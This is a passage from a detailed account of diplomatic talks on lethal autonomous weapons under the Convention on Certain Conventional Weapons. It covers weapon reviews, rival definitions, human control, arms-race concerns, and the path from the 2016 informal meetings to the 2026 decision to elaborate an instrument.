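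Article 36 also suggested that whether a government found the concept useful probably depended on whether it wanted to develop the weapons. Pakistan is a counterexample, because it wanted a ban but called itself "equally confused" by the term. France does not fit well either, since it said it had no plans for such weapons. But a government that opposed a ban did have reason to be wary of endorsing the term, however modest it sounded. Wareham wrote that for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a requirement of meaningful human control "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban".

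### Weapon reviews

Several governments preferred to rely on weapon reviews, an existing remedy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States raised these reviews in the opening debate. Legal experts William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen later recommended them instead of a ban or moratorium. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) names Germany and the United States as the main advocates of weapon reviews and greater transparency.

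Weapon reviewers consider how an army normally intends to use a weapon. The American delegation said its reviewers ask whether that use would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule prohibits it. Reviewers can also attach conditions, so they might approve an autonomous gun for use at sea but not in towns. Autonomous weapons are harder to review. A soldier with a rifle chooses the target, but if the weapon chooses, reviewers have to establish whether it can follow the rules on targeting, and what happens if its software fails or someone hacks it. Switzerland said this could take extensive testing, and that armies should not field a system that failed to behave predictably and lawfully.

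The United States wanted the parties to agree in November 2015 on a document describing a sound review process for all weapons, perhaps a set of best practices or a political declaration. It presented this as an interim step that would not endorse autonomous weapons. Germany suggested that governments use the CCW to publish their national procedures.

Few states had weapon review procedures to publish. Boulanin lists only ten that had them (Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States), when the CCW had 121 parties. China, India and Israel are not on the list.

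China asked why governments had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the older duty to review weapons was sufficient. China and India also objected that each state reviews its own weapons by its own criteria, with little transparency and no international oversight. India pointed out that armies often add autonomy to existing weapons gradually, which makes it unclear when an upgraded missile becomes a new weapon that needs a review.

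The NGOs agreed with much of this. Article 36 asked how reviewers who approved a weapon for defence could make sure nobody used it to attack. The campaigners mainly complained that weapon reviews ignore the moral question, since a reviewer who finds that a machine can obey the law has no reason to ask whether it should kill people at all. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC encouraged every state to conduct reviews but thought there were too many issues to leave to national lawyers.

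These are strong objections to relying on weapon reviews alone, but weaker reasons not to improve the reviews. The ten states included several of those most likely to build autonomous weapons, and a stricter review in Washington or Moscow could stop a bad design years before any treaty did. Getting those states to share their results would be difficult. Russia doubted that countries developing the technology would be open about it, given their commercial and competitive interests, and joined China and India in calling the discussion of transparency premature.

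### The AI researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke on the first expert panel. He urged governments to act soon because AI was advancing rapidly. He called defining autonomy "straight-forward" and thought it should be possible to tell whether a weapon allowed meaningful human control by examining its hardware or software. Inspection may be harder than he suggested, since a government would have to show outsiders its code and could change it after they left. Russell also said a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI, a concern France and others had raised in 2014. He told delegates that AI researchers were working out a common position because silence could damage their field's reputation.

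On 28 July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter on autonomous weapons. The signatories expected these weapons to become feasible within years, not decades. They argued that an arms race was almost inevitable if one major military power pushed ahead with developing them. They also argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials, and so would become cheap and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. They called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers eventually signed, including Russell and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

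The argument about proliferation does not depend on whether the machines could obey the law, and it gets stronger as they improve. It has a weakness as a case for a treaty, because if the weapons are so cheap and easy to make, a ban would be hard to enforce against the people the signatories feared most. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" would have exempted Phalanx, and the phrase "meaningful human control" came from the campaigners.

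The letter had little visible effect on the CCW. Eight of the nine states that Boulanin lists as supporting a ban in March 2016 had already backed one by the end of the April 2015 meeting, and in November the parties agreed only to a third informal meeting. The clearest connection is a research grant from the institute that funded Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, to develop the concept for that third meeting, but the grant did not result from the letter.

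### The common ground in Biontino's report

Biontino presented a draft report of nearly 30 pages on the last afternoon and took comments from India, Cuba, the United States and others. Like Simon-Michel's report, it was the chair's own account. According to Morley, the draft recorded support for continuing the discussions in the CCW and noted that some delegations were also open to other forums. Boulanin quotes its boldest claim, that common understandings had emerged, including "a rejection of fully autonomous weapons systems" that decide to use force against humans without human intervention.

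About two-thirds of the states in the opening debate mentioned the need for some form of human control, and Russia spoke for the first time of the "unacceptability of losing control". Germany ruled out acquiring any system that would take life-and-death decisions with no possibility of human intervention. As in 2014, no state said it was developing such a system.

But the agreement was easier to reach because the terms were still undefined. Missile defences were no obstacle, since the sentence was about force against humans. The United Kingdom could reject fully autonomous weapons while believing that they might never exist. Israel had told the meeting that such systems would not really be "making decisions", because they would operate as humans had designed and programmed them. It could therefore accept the sentence and still buy the weapons. By Wareham's account, only Israel and the United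 States explicitly kept that option open.

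## From the 2016 meeting to formal talks, and what those talks have produced

When the parties met in November 2015, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Switzerland wanted to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) immediately. CCW members had used such groups for years to work on mines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States thought it was too early to form one. None of the seven countries had called for a ban, so they were arguing more about pace than about the outcome.

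Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided, secured a compromise. Experts would meet informally for a third time, in April 2016, and the chair would again report in his personal capacity. But the mandate, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, added that the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work", which gave delegates a text to negotiate. The parties would then consider any recommendations in December 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting they hold every five years. The compromise also gave a reluctant state two chances to block a GGE and delayed formal talks until 2017 at the earliest.

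### Where governments stood

Biontino again chaired the meeting, held from 11 to 15 April 2016. Wareham counted 94 countries in attendance, 82 of them parties to the CCW, and 67 states that had spoken publicly on the subject since 2013.

Support for a ban grew slowly at first. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan wanted one in May 2014, and by March 2016 Boulanin listed nine states, having added Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine and Zimbabwe. Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua raised the total to 14 during the April meeting, where Chile's delegate told campaigners to "put us on the list". By December there were 19. The group had less weight in the CCW than its size implied. Only 11 of the 14 states that supported a ban in April could take part in the convention's decisions, because Egypt had signed it without ratifying it, and Ghana and Zimbabwe had not joined. The group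 included no permanent member of the Security Council.

Many more governments wanted people to keep some control over the weapons but had not settled on a legal remedy. The Netherlands said it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, but could not support a moratorium. It promised to review its policy in five years. Switzerland thought it too early to separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. Norway said that many core rules of international humanitarian law presume human judgement.

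Other governments resisted new law more firmly. Australia and Turkey considered existing law sufficient, as did the Netherlands, which shows how much the positions overlapped. France and Italy called a ban premature, and Canada did not think a ban was the best approach "now". The United Kingdom and Israel opposed a ban. The United States said its policy neither encouraged nor prohibited developing the weapons, though it also spoke of gains in precision and fewer civilian casualties.

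The positions of China, India and Russia were less clear. Acheson (2016) complained in *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* that China and Russia spent the meetings questioning other states' motives without giving their own views. China repeated an earlier proposal to ban "certain evil weapons" pre-emptively, but it declined to define the weapons under discussion.

### The Swiss and French definitions

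Biontino devoted all of Tuesday to working definitions, and more governments than ever before offered one. The Swiss and French proposals differed most usefully.

Switzerland based its definition on the law, covering any weapon that could partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by IHL, notably choosing and attacking targets. The Swiss left out lethality because such a weapon could also attack property. The definition was meant to help governments agree on what to examine, without implying that every weapon it covered was bad. They would then ask what each kind of system needed to comply with the law.

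France described a much rarer machine that would move over land or sea without human help, select and engage targets, adapt to an unpredictable environment and carry out a mission a human had given it. France accepted that such a weapon would not be entirely predictable.

The Harpy, the loitering munition that UNIDIR had used as an example, falls within the Swiss definition because it finds and attacks radars without a person approving each attack. The French definition could exclude it because it follows a fixed routine and adapts to very little. A stationary gun that chose human targets along a border would also fall outside the French definition because it cannot move, although it would raise most of the objections that delegations had discussed since 2014.

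The British definition was narrower still, because it still required human-like understanding. British delegates submitted three pages defining these weapons and said the same day that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer on the expert panel, answered this objection well by saying that treaties do not always define weapons exhaustively and that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end.

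India called the definitions "self-serving", saying their sponsors wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them. This was largely accurate. Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed defining LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control, so anyone who accepted his definition had nearly accepted his case for a ban. The British definition favoured the case against a ban. The Swiss definition favoured neither side, which may be why Canada and New Zealand liked the approach and even Russia found it interesting. But it was easy to like because a government could adopt it without giving up any weapon.

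At least 16 states said that LAWS did not yet exist. Egypt asked why, in that case, they were difficult to ban and why countries had national policies on them. Acheson doubted the states' claim and pointed to the Harpy and to Taranis, an experimental British unmanned aircraft. Whether the Harpy counts as a LAWS depends on how the term is defined.

### Arms races, escalation and terrorism

The last two sessions dealt with security between states. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian speaker, warned of an arms race and higher military spending. He also listed ways armies could lose control of the weapons, including jamming, hacking and design faults. Other speakers discussed the risk that the weapons would spread to terrorists and other armed groups.

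That morning, Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli speaker, had shared the Holy See's worry that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already reduce that risk, so autonomy may make little difference where a government can attack from a safe distance. It could make more of a difference where an operation would otherwise need ground troops, or more drone pilots than an army has.

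India saw a high risk of escalation when both sides in a conflict had such weapons. Suppose two navies post armed drones around a disputed reef. One drone misidentifies a patrol boat's turn as an attack and fires, the other side's drones fire back within seconds, and both governments must respond to losses from attacks that nobody ordered. John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about accidents of this general kind. Better compliance with IHL would not prevent them, since every target in the example could be lawful once fighting had begun.

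The opposing case rested on military advantage. Eneken Tikk-Ringas, from Estonia, said advanced capabilities are an important part of deterrence. That gives a government a real reason to want the weapons, but its rivals have the same reason, which is how arms races start. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan former head of disarmament at the UN, responded to the general worry about arms races by citing historical cases in which prohibitions had prevented them.

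Collin Koh, from Singapore, doubted that the weapons would spread widely. He had studied naval systems in the Asia-Pacific and thought most countries could not afford them. AI researchers had predicted in a 2015 open letter that autonomous weapons would be cheap. Both could be right, since an uncrewed submarine costs far more than a small drone with targeting software, but cheap systems are enough to cause proliferation. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Farge (2026) reported growing alarm by November 2026 over the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and Sudan is one of the world's poorer countries.

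Only Canada, China, India and Pakistan spoke in the two sessions on security, compared with twenty-two governments in Wednesday's session on weapon reviews. Some of the others may have preferred not to discuss their military plans. Pakistan asked whether the CCW was giving security enough attention and whether the General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament could help. The concern was reasonable, because the CCW exists to limit suffering in war, and a weapon that complied with IHL but made wars more likely would not fit easily within that purpose.

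### The April recommendations

Biontino needed four drafts and three rounds of off-the-record consultations to reach agreement on the final afternoon. The meeting recommended that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE open to all states. According to Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Arms Debate Set for Next Step* (2016), the group would start work in 2017, for a period still to be settled, and try to agree on "possible recommendations on options". It would also seek a working definition and consider how international law applied. Its many other topics included ethics, arms races, proliferation to armed groups, cyber operations and the threshold for conflict.

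Biontino reported a "rapprochement" between "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The compromise was "appropriate human involvement", which is weaker than either because a technician who only switches a weapon on is involved in its use.

Biontino responded to objections by changing the wording or postponing the decision. India accepted a mention of weapon reviews after he added "in the context of LAWS". China was dissatisfied with the text but willing to accept it, and Cuba accepted it as a compromise. Many delegations wanted the GGE to meet for about six weeks over 2017 and 2018, but a footnote left the length of the meetings to later consultations.

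Russia had a more basic objection, calling formal talks "premature" because delegations still had "divergent and conflicting positions" on what they were discussing. It did not block the recommendations, but described them as informal and said they would not prejudge the Review Conference. That reading was easy to defend because the recommendations used the word "may".

### The decision of 16 December 2016

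A preparatory committee met at the end of August, and Reaching Critical Will recorded widespread support there for a GGE. Human Rights Watch (2016) told the committee it wanted the process to lead to a sixth CCW protocol banning the weapons.

On 16 December the parties decided to establish the GGE, which the April recommendations had said they "may" do. The decision appears in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). They chose Amandeep Singh Gill of India to chair the group and told it to follow the April recommendations, so its task did not change. The main difference was time, as the GGE got ten days in 2017 and none in 2018, about a third of the six weeks many had wanted. It would report to the parties in November 2017, and they would have to agree by consensus to let it continue.

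Russia did not block the decision, though eight months earlier it had considered formal talks premature. The short mandate probably helped, since Russia could accept one year of discussion and then reconsider. The parties welcomed the discussions at the three informal meetings but only took note of the chairs' reports, so Biontino's 2015 claim that delegations agreed in rejecting fully autonomous weapons gained no official standing.

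Even the ten planned days of meetings depended on funding. The first session was to take place in April 2017 if the financial conditions were met by 1 March, and otherwise in August. Too many states were behind on their payments, so it took place in neither month. The GGE first met on 13 November 2017, for five days.

### Progress or delay

Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) welcomed the decision, noting that earlier GGEs had led to binding protocols. One was the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, though years of work in a GGE on cluster munitions produced no protocol. Wareham thought a formal group would raise expectations of a concrete result, and pointed out that the UN would translate its main documents, which would help smaller delegations. But a GGE needs consensus for its report, whereas Simon-Michel and Biontino could write down what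 they thought they had heard.

Supporters of the informal meetings could also point to what governments had learned. Few had a national policy in 2014. By 2016 several had submitted papers and definitions, and the Dutch had adopted a policy on human control. Others saw little movement. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), by two people who attended the third meeting, returned to a list that the human rights lawyer Sarah Knuckey had drawn up after the first, and found that definitions, human control, accountability and weapon reviews were all still open. Both assessments seem right, because individual governments had better answers than in 2014 but had not agreed on any of them.

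Acheson called the GGE's mandate "unambitious" and thought the states that wanted to slow or stop the talks were mostly rich and militarily advanced. Russia's argument in April shows how the consensus rule helps a state that wants to slow or stop talks. Russia treated disagreement as a reason not to begin formal talks, although formal talks are the usual way to resolve disagreement, and any state can easily prolong a disagreement. The rule does at least keep the main military powers in the talks.

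### The formal talks, 2017–2026

In its first week, the GGE agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for using them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. Most delegations had accepted both points since 2014.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit anything. The chair put matters not yet ready for consensus in a separate paper, the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). He wrote it from his own point of view, much as Biontino had done.

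The next real change came in November 2023, when the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they had asked only for recommendations on options. From 2024 the group, under a Dutch chair, worked on a "rolling text" that the chair revised between sessions. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

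The parties took up the question at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. That week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for binding rules at 98 states. The campaign's 2016 count of 19 used a stricter test, support for a ban, whereas a binding instrument could regulate many of the weapons without banning them. The shift is still large. Farge reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

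Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and is openly angry, described in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened. At the start of the week, most states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, its supporters gave up the word "protocol" on the final night, and at about two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

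AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) confirms the change of verb. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", and that the work should take two years. The verb may matter less than the campaigners feared, because the UN General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it launched talks on a binding cybercrime convention. Losing "protocol" was more serious because the agreement, Farge reported, leaves open whether the new measures will be legally binding. The parties could spend two years on a text and finish with a political declaration.

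Thoeni called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Løvold concluded that governments serious about rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW, and Farge found that some observers and former military officials thought states should be prepared to consider this. A binding protocol within the CCW would still need the consent of Russia and the United States.
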